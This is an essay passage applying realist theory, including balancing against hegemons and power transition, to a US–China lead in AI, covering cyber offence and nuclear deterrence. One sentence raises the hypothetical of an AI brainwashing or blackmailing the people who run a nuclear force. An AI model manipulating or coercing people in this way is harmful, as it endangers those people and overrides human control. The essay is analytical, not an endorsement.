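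Mearsheimer also argues that recklessness gives sensible states a reason to want more power. A reckless state is harder to deter, and a state's own allies may also be reckless and fail to help it. The safest course is to be strong enough not to need them. He applied this to China, reasoning that if great powers often behave foolishly, China may do so as it grows, so the United States should take risks to keep its advantage. He was working from Waltz's assumptions here rather than his own.

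Mearsheimer (2011) made the same case against Glaser two years later, in *Realists as Idealists*. He accepted that the world would be much more peaceful if nearly every state followed Glaser's theory, but argued that the first state to do so would be surrounded by states that had not changed, and might have to behave aggressively to stay safe. He saw no way to convert them all at once. An American government convinced that restraint in AI was wise would have the same problem if it could not tell whether the Chinese government agreed.

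But Mearsheimer also concedes that when a sensible state builds up its power for protection, reckless rivals may feel more threatened and become more aggressive. If rivals are likely to overreact, a leader also has reason to be careful about how far ahead it gets. His argument shows that a state among reckless neighbours needs a bigger margin of safety than Waltz suggests, but not that it needs dominance. Mearsheimer stops short of claiming that it does, since on Waltz's assumptions a bid for hegemony would still be self-defeating.

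A bid for AI dominance would count against Waltz only if it went unpunished, and it is hard to know how long to wait for the punishment. Waltz said in 2000 that his theory could predict that a new balance would form, but not when. He expected China to become a great power "even without trying very hard", and it has. He also expected Japan's reluctance to acquire nuclear weapons to fade as memories of the war faded. Japan still has none, but since he gave no date, he could say that the memories have not faded yet. A fair test of his theory in AI therefore needs a time limit. If one state gained AI dominance and kept it for, say, twenty years, with no rival able to offset it and no loss of safety, Waltz's warning would have failed in that case.

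### What each theory expects in AI

China's attempts to catch up in AI give little reason to favor either offensive or defensive realism, because both expect a challenger to try to catch up. Even Waltz, a defensive realist, thought it a "structural anomaly" for a country to choose not to become a great power when it had the means, and he doubted that any country could stick to that choice for long.

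The leader's conduct is more informative, because only offensive realists expect the leader to keep widening its lead. If it does, a defensive realist has to attribute this to domestic politics or bad judgement, then wait to see what harm it does the leader. The table includes the security curve because it makes a different prediction about third states, those that are neither the leader nor its main challenger.

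| | Offensive realism | Defensive realism | Security curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Widens its lead whenever the risks and costs are tolerable | Should stop at a lead that deters attack; if it goes further, it ends up less safe | Stops near the first threshold, or tries for the second if it thinks it can get there |
| Challenger | Tries to catch up, or lies low until it can | Tries to catch up, alone or with allies | Tries to catch up while resistance can still work |
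| Third states | Great powers balance or pass the buck; weak states may have to join the stronger side | Tend to balance, and more so as the leader grows | Mostly join the leader in the first stage, resist it in the middle stage and join it again in the third |
| What would count against it | A leader could safely have taken a commanding lead and chose not to | A leader gains dominance and keeps it for decades without becoming less safe | Resistance is weak in the middle stage or strong in the third, by thresholds that researchers set beforehand |

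## Whether the international system punishes bids for hegemony

Waltz's warning depends on a reading of history. Its core, according to Christopher Layne's *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), is that bids for hegemony fail because other states balance against them. This is a causal claim, and a bid can fail for other reasons, such as an army starving in Russia. Other states can also balance and still lose.

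### The bids that failed

In each of the four failed bids that Slenzok counted, some of the great powers that eventually won had first stood aside or helped.

| Bid | Great powers that first stood aside or helped | Winning coalition complete | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic France | Prussia stayed neutral until 1806; Russia became an ally in 1807; Austria and Prussia sent troops for the 1812 invasion of Russia | 1813 | Defeat in 1814 and again in 1815 |
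| Imperial Germany | Italy was a German ally until 1915; the United States stayed neutral until 1917 | 1917 | Defeat in 1918 |
| Nazi Germany | The Soviet Union signed a pact with Hitler in 1939; the United States stayed out until December 1941 | 1941 | Defeat in 1945 |
| Imperial Japan | The United States sold it oil until 1941; the Soviet Union stayed neutral until August 1945 | 1945 | Defeat in 1945 |

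Germany and Japan created much of the coalition against them by attacking other countries. Stalin entered the war because Germany had invaded the Soviet Union, not to stop Germany from growing too strong. The United States came closer to doing what Waltz's theory predicts, since it armed Britain and cut off Japan's oil months before it was at war with either Germany or Japan. But Japan attacked the United States, and Hitler then declared war on it.

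*The Best Defense*, a review of Mearsheimer's book in The National Interest, argues that threatened states are tempted to pass the buck, so an aspiring hegemon may defeat several of them one at a time before the survivors realise that only a great coalition can stop it. Napoleon, for example, beat Austria in 1805, Prussia in 1806 and Russia in 1807.

Buck-passing explains why states wait, but not why Austria and Prussia marched with Napoleon in 1812. They did so partly because he had beaten them. *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems* (Frendem, 2016), a doctoral thesis on Europe between 1683 and 1913, gives a more general reason why a state might side with the strongest power. A great power must fear its neighbours as well as the would-be hegemon. If it joins a coalition against the hegemon, it has fewer troops to guard its other borders, and a hostile neighbour may ally with the hegemon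 against it. If it joins the hegemon, it is safer from the neighbour but makes hegemony more likely. Frendem expects it to choose the smaller risk, and to mix the two policies if both risks are large. Neighbours can be as dangerous as hegemons. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided the whole of Poland between 1772 and 1795, though none of them was close to dominating Europe.

Counting the American success, one bid in five has succeeded, which is very little evidence. If each bid had a 40 percent chance of success and the five were independent, the chance of seeing at most one success would be 0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴, or about 34 percent. So the record doesn't rule out fairly good odds, though a government that cares about survival should hardly risk it on a 40 percent chance.

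The list may also be skewed. *The Past and Future of War* adds Spain under Philip II and France under Louis XIV, which also failed, and attributes such bids to the hubris of leaders. If overconfident leaders make most of the bids, their failures are poor evidence of what would happen to a careful leader. But the list also leaves out any government that wanted hegemony and never tried for it because it expected a coalition to form against it. The prospect of balancing would have deterred those governments without a war, so the list may understate its effect.

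### The bid that succeeded

The United States took about half of Mexico's territory in the 1840s. Its neighbours were too weak to stop its rise, so any coalition against it would have had to come from Europe.

European powers made limited attempts to check American dominance of the hemisphere. France put an emperor on the throne of Mexico in the 1860s, during the American Civil War, and withdrew its troops soon after the war ended. Britain had a large navy and a long Canadian border to defend, but it chose to give way. In 1895 the United States demanded that Britain submit a boundary dispute with Venezuela to arbitration, and Britain eventually agreed. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to an equal say over any canal across Central America.

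Britain and France had more pressing worries closer to home. The rivalries that led European states to ally against France and later Germany also kept them from allying against the United States. Whether states form a coalition against a bid for hegemony may therefore depend less on the bidder's strength than on whether the states that could stop it have more urgent concerns.

### Land powers and sea powers

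The most systematic evidence comes from the political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson, who asked whether great powers formed coalitions against the leading state more often as its share of power grew. Their first study, from 2005, covered leading land powers in Europe from 1495 to 1999. Levy and Thompson (2007) reported in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to hegemony, but not against weaker leading states. Fiammenghi based his first threshold on this work.

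*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) found the reverse pattern at sea, where balancing coalitions were fewer and smaller when power in the global maritime system was more concentrated. Great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups. If this is right, scholars who wondered why nobody balanced against the United States after the Cold War had no reason to be puzzled, because they were applying a rule about European land powers to a power across an ocean.

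American Power's *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), a blog post, reprints Levy and Thompson's explanation of why sea powers threaten other states less than land powers do. A large army can cross a border, seize land and depose a government. A sea power has a smaller army and less reason to use it, because it mostly wants access to markets. Other states may resent its terms of trade, but Levy and Thompson think this resentment is much weaker than the fear of invasion. The leading sea power has usually also been the leading economy, as the Netherlands was in the seventeenth century and Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, so other states profit from being on good terms with it. They may also want its help against a neighboring land power.

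*By Land or by Sea* (2025) argues that wars of conquest, which destroy wealth, became a poor way to compete once countries could grow powerful through industry and commerce. Sea powers therefore have less reason to frighten other states, since they gain little by conquering them.

Balancing at sea was rarer, but it happened during the American War of Independence, when France and Spain went to war with Britain. By the end of 1780, Britain and the Dutch were also at war.

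David Blagden, a British scholar of international security, raised two objections in a published exchange with Levy and Thompson in 2011. He argued first that geography may explain their result. Britain and the United States were sea powers, but they were also hard to reach and badly placed to invade anyone, so other states may have tolerated them because of their location rather than their aims. He also objected that Levy and Thompson counted alliances but left out internal balancing, such as Germany's building of a battle fleet before 1914 to resist Britain, the leading sea power.

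The Dutch case helps a little with the first objection, because the Dutch led at sea but had a land border. In 1672 France and England attacked them together. That favours Blagden, since a sea power not protected by water was soon in serious trouble. Within two years, however, Austria and Spain had joined the Dutch and England had made peace. The great powers of the Continent ended up more worried about the French army than about Dutch trade, as Levy and Thompson would expect. One case can't separate the two explanations, and they partly overlap anyway, because a state surrounded by water needs ships more than soldiers, and without soldiers it cannot take much territory. But Levy and Thompson mainly contrast hegemony over land and people with hegemony over markets, and a state could in principle dominate markets without being an island.

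The objection about internal balancing is more serious. If states rarely ally against a distant leader but often arm or industrialise against it, the finding concerns the form of resistance, not the amount. An American government that relied on Levy and Thompson to predict that nobody would resist its lead in AI could be right that no alliance would form against it and still lose the lead to a rival working alone.

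Schuessler, Shifrinson and Blagden (2022) argue in *Revisiting Insularity and Expansion* that, despite its stopping power, water has also helped the United States to expand by means short of conquest, because a state with little to fear at home can send more of its power abroad. On this view, the United States may have expanded a great deal in ways that did not alarm the great powers enough to unite them, so the lack of a coalition does not show that it held back.

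It isn't obvious whether a leader in AI should count as a land power or a sea power. A country that sells cheap, useful models to everyone resembles a sea power, and most states will respond to its lead by buying the models. But Levy and Thompson's reasoning depends on whether the leader can threaten another state's territory and government. AI that could disable a rival's air defences or find its hidden missiles would pose that threat from any distance, and the leader should then expect other states to ally against it, as European states did against powers with large armies.

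### Hegemony outside modern Europe

Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, object to how realists have tested balance-of-power theory. Scholars developed the theory to explain modern Europe, so evidence from modern Europe cannot show that it holds elsewhere. But Waltz had written that hegemony leads to balance, and has done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate", a claim that covers ancient Assyria as well as Napoleonic France.

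They therefore collected eight case studies of earlier or non-European systems, including Assyria, the Greek city-states, ancient India, China before its unification, and the Americas between 1400 and 1800. They asked whether states mostly respond to a hegemonic threat by balancing, and whether systems normally have two or more great powers. For the second question, they also used a larger database to measure how power was distributed in each decade.

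*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined cases spanning more than 2,000 years and reported no general tendency toward balance, contrary to what the theory predicts.

Ancient China is the clearest case of the system failing to stop a bid for hegemony. Between 230 and 221 BC the state of Qin conquered its six remaining rivals. They had allied against it many times, but Qin bribed their ministers and befriended distant states while attacking nearby ones. Its dynasty fell to rebellions within fifteen years of unification, so one could say that its rulers suffered for overreaching. But the next dynasty, the Han, reunited most of the empire, and the old rivals did not return as independent great powers.

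Rome came to dominate Greece partly by invitation. In 201 BC Pergamum and Rhodes asked Rome for help against Philip V of Macedon. Rome defeated Philip, and within sixty years it controlled Greece. Pergamum and Rhodes balanced against the neighbour they feared most, as one would expect from Frendem's theory, but in doing so they brought in a far stronger power.

Assyria fits Waltz's theory somewhat better. It dominated the Middle East for about a century, until the Babylonians and Medes joined forces and destroyed Nineveh in 612 BC. Waltz set no deadline for a new balance, so he could count Assyria as a success for the theory, although an Assyrian king with a normal lifespan could have died before that balance formed.

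Whether the historical record shows balance or hegemony depends partly on how one measures it. China had several great powers for more than two centuries before Qin won, so balance was normal there if one counts decades, even though the system ended in hegemony. Counting decades is more useful to a government that wants to know what it will face in its own time, while the final outcome matters more for Waltz's claim that hegemonies do not last.

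Defenders of the theory can also limit its scope, as Levy and Thompson had already done in 2007, when they wrote that the arrangements behind five centuries of European and maritime history probably do not generalise to other systems. In 2010 they still thought that the rule about land powers might hold in some other continental systems. Levy's *Research Summary* (2022) treats the exceptions as an open puzzle, since balancing blocked hegemony in Europe for a thousand years but did not stop it in China.

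Europe may have avoided domination by a single state partly because powers at its edges kept helping to resist it. Britain could pay for coalitions from behind the Channel, Russia could retreat into its own territory, and the United States intervened from another continent in the twentieth century. The six states that Qin conquered could not count on similar help. If this help is what saved Europe, its history gives little reason to expect a bid for worldwide dominance to fail, because no great power would be outside the system to intervene.

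In Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), the political scientist Daniel Nexon summed up his review of four books on the subject. He judged that the stronger versions of the theory "cannot survive the combined weight of arguments and evidence" in them. A weak version might survive, but it would have to separate how states behave from the system that results, since states may often balance without producing a balance of power. Nexon doubted that such a weak theory would be distinctively realist, because scholars who expect hegemony also think that power and shifts in power matter.

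### The United States after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States became the only great power. If states balance against hegemons, a coalition should have formed against this one. In the early 1990s, Waltz and Layne predicted that new great powers would soon rise as counterweights. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that American primacy would be stable and that counterweights would not soon rise, because balancing becomes "prohibitively costly" once power is concentrated past a certain point.

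By 2006 Layne had conceded that he and Waltz had been wrong, and gave three reasons. Second-rank powers had felt pressure to align with the United States as well as to balance against it. The candidates for great-power status, Russia, China, Germany and Japan, all had problems at home. And balancing against an existing hegemon is harder than stopping one that is still rising, as Fiammenghi later argued.

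The third reason is a large concession, because it means that a state that gets through the dangerous stage quickly enough may escape punishment for a long time, which is roughly what Wohlforth had said. Layne still thought Wohlforth was wrong about how long it would last. He doubted that other states saw the United States as harmless, and thought they always had reason to offset so much power even if they did not fear an attack.

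American policy gave them some cause. A Pentagon planning document of 1992 made it an objective to prevent new great-power rivals from emerging in Europe and East Asia, and the national security strategy of 2002 said that other states should have no hope of equalling American power. Layne compares this to the Athenian leader Alcibiades, who told his city that it could not choose where its empire would stop, because it would be in danger of being ruled itself if it ceased to rule others. Alcibiades was urging an expedition to Sicily, which ended in disaster. (Athens, incidentally, was a leading sea power, and its growth frightened Sparta into war anyway.)

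When no military coalition formed, some scholars pointed to soft balancing, in which states resist a stronger one through diplomacy, institutions and economic measures, without arms or military alliances. The French foreign minister Hubert Védrine said in 1999 that all of French foreign policy aimed at a world with several poles. Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander objected in 2005 that soft balancing is ordinary diplomatic friction under a new name, an objection that Kaufman and colleagues report. Layne preferred to study what he called leash-slipping, in which a state builds up its forces to act more independently of the hegemon rather than out of fear of attack.

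Both ideas make the theory easier to confirm. If a French speech and a European defence project count as balancing, almost every hegemon will face it. Waltz's original claim was more interesting because it could turn out to be false, and it was false for at least the first fifteen years after the Soviet collapse.

### Economic prebalancing

Layne also described economic prebalancing, a strategy that has held up better and that he says others had already discussed. A state first closes the economic and technological gap with the hegemon and puts off arming, because an early arms buildup would slow its growth and might provoke the hegemon while the state was still weak. Layne wrote in 2006 that China was doing this.

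An invented example shows what a challenger gains and risks by delaying its arms buildup. Its economy starts at 50 and grows by 7 percent a year if it spends 2 percent of its income on arms, or by 5 percent if it spends 6 percent. After fifteen years, its economy is about 138 if it has waited and 104 if it armed early. If the challenger that waited now also starts spending 6 percent, it can buy 8.3 units of arms a year, against 6.2 for the one that armed early. But it has bought only 25 units so far, against 65. Waiting works only if nobody attacks before it catches up in total purchases, which takes about fourteen more years even if both now grow at 5 percent, or somewhat less if old weapons become useless.

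Layne took Beijing's talk of a "peaceful rise" as strong evidence that Chinese leaders feared this danger. It seems rather weak evidence, because a government that intended to rise peacefully would say the same.

The whole idea of prebalancing faces the same difficulty, because every government would like a richer and more advanced economy. Growth counts as prebalancing only if the hegemon is part of the reason for it. One sign would be that a state pays extra to avoid depending on the hegemon, for example by making at home what it could buy more cheaply abroad. Another would be a military buildup that follows once the economy can support it. China's drive for its own chips and AI models fits the first sign, and its military growth fits the second, although countries that get rich tend to buy more weapons whatever their motives.

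China has closed much of the gap with the United States. At market exchange rates, its economy was about an eighth the size of the American economy in 2000 and is now well over half. Frendem wrote in 2016 that American supremacy looked like a fleeting moment and that the world seemed to be returning to several great powers. Waltz and Layne correctly predicted that a counterweight would appear, but they expected it much sooner. Wohlforth, who expected American primacy to last, was right for about a quarter of a century.

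An anti-American alliance of great powers has still not formed. China and Russia cooperate closely but have not promised to fight for each other, and most of the world's other rich countries remain American allies. Japan is an ally mainly because it is much closer to China than to the United States. Defense Priorities (2024), which favours a more restrained American foreign policy, argues that pursuing primacy has united America's adversaries while discouraging its allies from paying for their own defence. Both effects are plausible, but the second counts against Waltz, since allies that rely on a hegemon's protection are not balancing against it.

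The main resistance to American dominance has come from China, which built up its own strength over decades rather than forming alliances. Levy and Thompson count alliances, so their data would barely reflect it. It is also unclear whether American dominance caused this resistance. If trade with the United States made China rich, as Mearsheimer complains, China's challenge grew out of the same openness that leads other states to tolerate a sea power. American limits on chip sales may slow China down, but they also give other countries a reason to ask whether the United States will keep selling to them.

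## How much power a lead in AI gives a state

Offensive and defensive realists both need to know how much power AI gives the country that leads in it, but they can't work this out from either theory. If rivals can copy each new model within months and nuclear weapons still deter invasion, the American lead is an ordinary advantage that other states can tolerate. If a leader could use AI to disarm its rivals, every great power would have reason to seek the lead or to fear whoever had it.

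### How long a lead lasts

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December 2026 how long ago a publicly available closed model had first matched the best open-weight ones. The gap was 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American one. Kimi's gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights a month earlier. By this measure, the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

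The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which matters more to armed forces than most of what general tests cover. In October, Alexander Barry of Epoch AI found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models, including on simulated attacks on company networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI then reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Kimi had matched a closed model Anthropic released in June, so the gap has stayed about the same while open models have become much more capable.

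These figures cover only publicly available models. American and Chinese companies may have had stronger ones in private for months.

A lead of months in AI is short compared with leads in earlier military technologies. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, from 1945 to 1949, and it still did not get the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe.

A lead of the same number of months can mean a small or a large difference in ability, depending on how fast the leader is improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind in the length of task they could complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the leader's task length doubles every 5.5 months, a 4.4-month lead lets it handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as the follower can. When the leader can do twelve-hour tasks, the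 follower can do tasks of about seven hours. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lead would let the leader handle tasks about 4.6 times as long.

Experts disagree about whether followers will keep up. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman describe the dispute in an essay in Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some expect rivals to imitate each breakthrough quickly, while others expect catching up to become slower and more expensive. According to Segal, the countries in front could pull further ahead if advanced models can speed up the development of their successors and doing so still takes enormous amounts of computing power and money.

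China's record so far supports those who expect quick imitation. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent. That seven-to-one advantage has produced a lead of only a few months in models. Computing power may matter more once the models exist, because a country with seven times as much can run roughly seven times as many copies of an equally demanding model.

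### Turning a lead into strength

Those copies add to a country's power only if people find good uses for them. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rose furthest when they spread a new general-purpose technology through the whole economy, whether or not they had invented it. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers and used machine tools in one industry after another. Japan later led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American firms made wider use of computers.

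How widely a country uses AI can matter more than how good its best model is. Suppose the country with the best model has a fifth of its workers using it, and it makes each of them 30 percent more productive. The economy gains 6 percent. If a rival's weaker model makes each user only 25 percent more productive but three fifths of its workers use it, the rival's economy gains 15 percent.

It is hard to tell which country this favours. The title of an August podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*, suggests that it doesn't favour the United States. But Ding found in 2023 that China was much weaker at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. In *AI's Economic Winners*, Patterson (2026) thought it impossible to say with much confidence who would gain most.

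Ding's theory fits economic power better than military power. The atomic bomb changed international politics without spreading through any economy, and one very effective military use of AI might do the same. The technologies he studied took decades to spread because engineers had to learn new skills and factories needed new machines. AI could spread faster if it can do some of the engineers' work.

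Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs that neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance, and he criticises the American government for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), notes that Kahl and Jim Mitre of RAND had earlier counted five separate races between the two countries. It isn't obvious which of these races would matter most in a war.

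Mitre returned to the problem in *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (RealClearPolitics, 2026), an article from *Foreign Affairs* whose subtitle refers to America's "struggle to convert tech breakthroughs into a real lead". Part of that struggle is industrial, because a country gains little from a good drone design if it cannot build the drone in large numbers. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Charles Ferguson (2026) expects AI to reorder military power, but thinks much will depend on whether the United States and Europe can reverse the decline of their defence industries.

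AI may also change which resources give a state power. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares AI to the railways, which increased the power of countries rich in the ingredients of steel. An index of national power from before AI could therefore mislead a government even if every number in it were correct.

### Attack and defence

As Jervis argued, how much a lead alarms other states should depend on whether it helps attackers more than defenders. There is good evidence that AI helps attackers in cyber operations. When software makers fix a flaw, they often publish the fix before it reaches all their users. Lee (2026) showed in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to work out attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

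Governments seem to be using these abilities already. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen wants the United States to build up "cyber overmatch" and would profit if Washington agreed, because it sells cyber services to the American government.

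Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. A lead of a few months is valuable for this because the leader's defenders can start repairs before its rivals have an equally capable model. For this reason, AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. But it acknowledges that its simulated networks have no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-guarded target.

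After a wave of serious security flaws came to light in October, Nathan Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the strain on emergency response teams was a sign that the system was working. He expected discoveries to keep rising for a long time before levelling off. AI may therefore favour attackers while the backlog of old flaws lasts and favour defenders more once it is cleared, though nobody knows how long clearing it will take.

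In a chapter of the RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon points out that cyber weapons can also make attackers cautious. A general who suspects that an enemy has hacked into his systems cannot be sure that a complicated operation will go to plan. If both sides are equally worried about this, both have another reason not to start a war. But if only one side can remove intruders from its own systems and disable the other's, it could gain a great deal, at least for a while.

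Fearon guesses that AI will favour defence on the battlefield, because attackers have to cross open ground and better sensors make them easier to hit. But he thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Japan or Australia might see American AI as protection, while China sees the same systems as a way to hold it back.

### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

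A decisive strategic advantage is a lead that would let one state impose its will on all others and keep that position, even against nuclear powers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence could provide one. He pointed to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a technological lead of perhaps two or three decades gave the American-led coalition a lopsided victory. He thought superintelligent systems could produce a lead of that size in a few years of research. The systems might then find submarines and mobile launchers, sabotage nuclear forces with tiny drones and greatly improve missile defence.

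Fearon doubts this. He argues that an attacker would have to destroy a rival's nuclear forces or stop nearly every warhead from arriving. An attack on command systems would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow it with force or overthrow the government. The table lists these routes and some of the responses he suggests.

| Route | What the attacker would need | How the rival could respond |
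|---|---|---|
| Destroy the weapons | The location of every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden warhead, and the means to hit them at about the same time | Decoys, random movements, submarines in inland lakes |
| Disable the command systems | A way into isolated networks, then a physical attack before the rival recovers | Stricter isolation, codes on paper |
| Block delivery | A near-perfect defence against missiles and every other means of delivery | Missiles that change course, underwater drones, warheads hidden in advance |

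Destroying all of a rival's weapons is hard even for an attacker who is very likely to destroy each one. If the rival has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each, independently of the rest, the chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, and on average two survive. For a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a chance of about 99.97 percent for each weapon. Real failures would not be independent, and one error in the software that separates missiles from decoys could ruin the whole attack.

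The attacker also cannot rehearse a disarming strike on Russia, whereas airlines and chess programs improve through millions of trials. Fearon therefore thinks that even a very capable AI could not give a trustworthy estimate of the odds. In their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani likewise doubted that AI would end nuclear deterrence soon, because the technical obstacles are severe and nuclear powers can adapt.

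Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run a nuclear force, though he thinks such an AI would cause even worse problems. He also accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, but he expects the threatened state to respond by protecting its weapons. This expectation is more convincing for Russia, which has thousands of warheads, than for North Korea, which has few weapons and less money for countermeasures.

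The state leading in AI could gain something even from an imperfect first-strike capability. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. If AI cut the expected retaliation from a hundred cities to two, the leading state might accept a higher risk. But losing two cities would still be far worse than giving way in most disputes between states.

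Much of the disagreement is about time. A new missile defence takes years to build, and a rival three to seven months behind would have comparable AI long before it was finished, and could use that AI to look for ways around the defence. The leader would need either a gap of years or AI that could turn designs into working weapons within weeks. It would also need to disarm Russia and China at the same time, be confident that the attack would work, and then stop both from rebuilding. Aschenbrenner expects AI and robots to speed up industry enough to make much of this possible. Fearon answers that factories and armies depend on thousands of decisions by people who disagree, and that better ideas don't settle their disagreements.

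On present evidence Fearon has the better argument. AI has found new mathematics and new software flaws very quickly, but nothing suggests that it can build and field a weapons system in weeks. If Fearon is right, Mearsheimer's nuclear exception does not yet apply to AI. Governments may still fear that it does, which could tempt them to attack a rival's AI projects.

### When a challenger draws level

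Even if no state can disarm its rivals, AI could change which state is strongest. Power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in *World Politics* (1958), holds that a major war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant state. While the gap is wide, the dominant state has no need to fight and the challenger has no hope of winning. When the two are nearly equal, the challenger may think it can win a better position, and the dominant state may think this is its last chance to stop the challenger.

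Organski's view is almost the reverse of Waltz's. Waltz worried about states that become too strong, while Organski thought a large, settled advantage kept the peace. Organski also paid more attention to growth at home than to alliances, and he considered whether the challenger accepts the existing international order. In *The War Ledger* (1980), he and Jacek Kugler found that the strongest powers fought each other only when one was overtaking another, and only in about half of those cases. This finding rests on a small number of wars, and the United States overtook Britain without a war between them.

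Power transition theory treats a state's power as the product of its population, its economic productivity and its government's ability to put resources to use. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that the theory is well suited to studying AI because AI directly affects these sources of power. For example, a government could use AI to collect taxes or direct industry more effectively. The paper's argument is conceptual, so it cannot establish which country will gain most.

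Researchers often treat a challenger as roughly equal when it has between 80 and 120 percent of the dominant state's power. In an invented example, a challenger starts at 70 percent and grows by 4 percent a year while the dominant state grows by 2 percent. It reaches the dangerous range in about seven years and stays there for about twenty-one more. If AI raises the dominant state's growth to 4 percent as well, the challenger stays at 70 percent. If AI instead raises the challenger's growth to 8 percent, it reaches the range in a little over two years and leaves it about seven years later.

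At market exchange rates, China's economy is still well below 80 percent of the size of America's, but adjusted for price differences between the two countries, it has been the larger one for around a decade. By the second measure, the dangerous period began before the current AI models existed, and AI will affect how it ends.

### The cost of staying ahead

A leader can also weaken itself by paying for its lead. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. To keep its share of the new capacity, a country must therefore add about 2.5 times as much each year as the year before, or nearly sixteen times as much after three years. Spending need not rise that fast, because computing gets cheaper as chips improve, but no economy could sustain this growth for long.

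Niall Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt argue in an October essay for *Foreign Affairs*, as translated by 虎嗅网, that being able to afford the AI race may be more decisive than building human-level AI first. They think a great power can manage only two of three things: a technological lead, military commitments around the world and generous welfare at home. In 2024 the United States already spent more on interest payments (about $881 billion) than on defence (about $874 billion).

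Their main historical example is HMS *Dreadnought*, which the British navy launched in 1906. The ship was so much better than earlier battleships that it made the rest of Britain's fleet obsolete and gave Germany a chance to catch up. Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, just as its government was introducing old-age pensions. An AI company can weaken its own lead in a similar way when it finds a better training method that its rivals soon copy, because its investment in the old method loses much of its value.

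The example is less damning than it looks, because Britain won the naval race and still had more dreadnoughts than Germany when war came in 1914. The race strained British finances, but Britain's financial ruin came from fighting two world wars.

The economist Andrew Watt objected to the essay's treatment of debt. A state that borrows in its own currency, as the United States and China mostly do, faces no crushing burden from the debt itself. The limit is on resources, because the electricity and engineers used for AI cannot also be used for something else. The essay's argument about public budgets also fits the United States poorly. Segal reports that the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-military AI research in fiscal year 2025, while private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. If the spending proves excessive, American investors will bear much of the loss.

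Realists care about the cost of the AI race mainly in comparison with what rivals spend. If the race takes the same share of American and Chinese resources, both states become poorer but the balance between them does not change. The race weakens the leader relative to its rival only if following costs less than leading. China's ability to stay within a few months of the United States with a seventh of the computing power suggests that it does.

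### Land power or sea power

Levy and Thompson argue that great powers unite against land powers but seldom against sea powers. If they are right, how other states respond to a lead in AI depends on whether that lead is more like land power or sea power, and this may differ from one state to another.

For nuclear-armed states, AI so far looks more like sea power because, if Fearon is right, the leader cannot use it to conquer a country that can retaliate. China and Russia may dislike the American lead and try to reduce it, but they can survive it as long as they trust their nuclear forces.

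States without nuclear weapons are more exposed. An attacker with much better AI could disable their air defences and communications and then send in drones, or stir up their populations with convincing propaganda. A small state near the leader could see this threat as much like a large army across the border. A small state far away may fear a neighbour more and want the leader's help against it.

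Sea powers also did harm. Niall Ferguson and his co-authors argue that Britain dominated the nineteenth century mainly by controlling coaling stations, shipping routes, undersea telegraph cables and finance. Other countries benefited from these in peacetime. But when war broke out in August 1914, Britain cut Germany's cables within hours, and its blockade later contributed to severe hunger there.

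If a country that supplies AI cut off its customers today, the damage would be limited, because few hospitals, power grids or armies need the most advanced models to function. The more they come to rely on these models, the more a supplier could threaten another state's survival without using military force.

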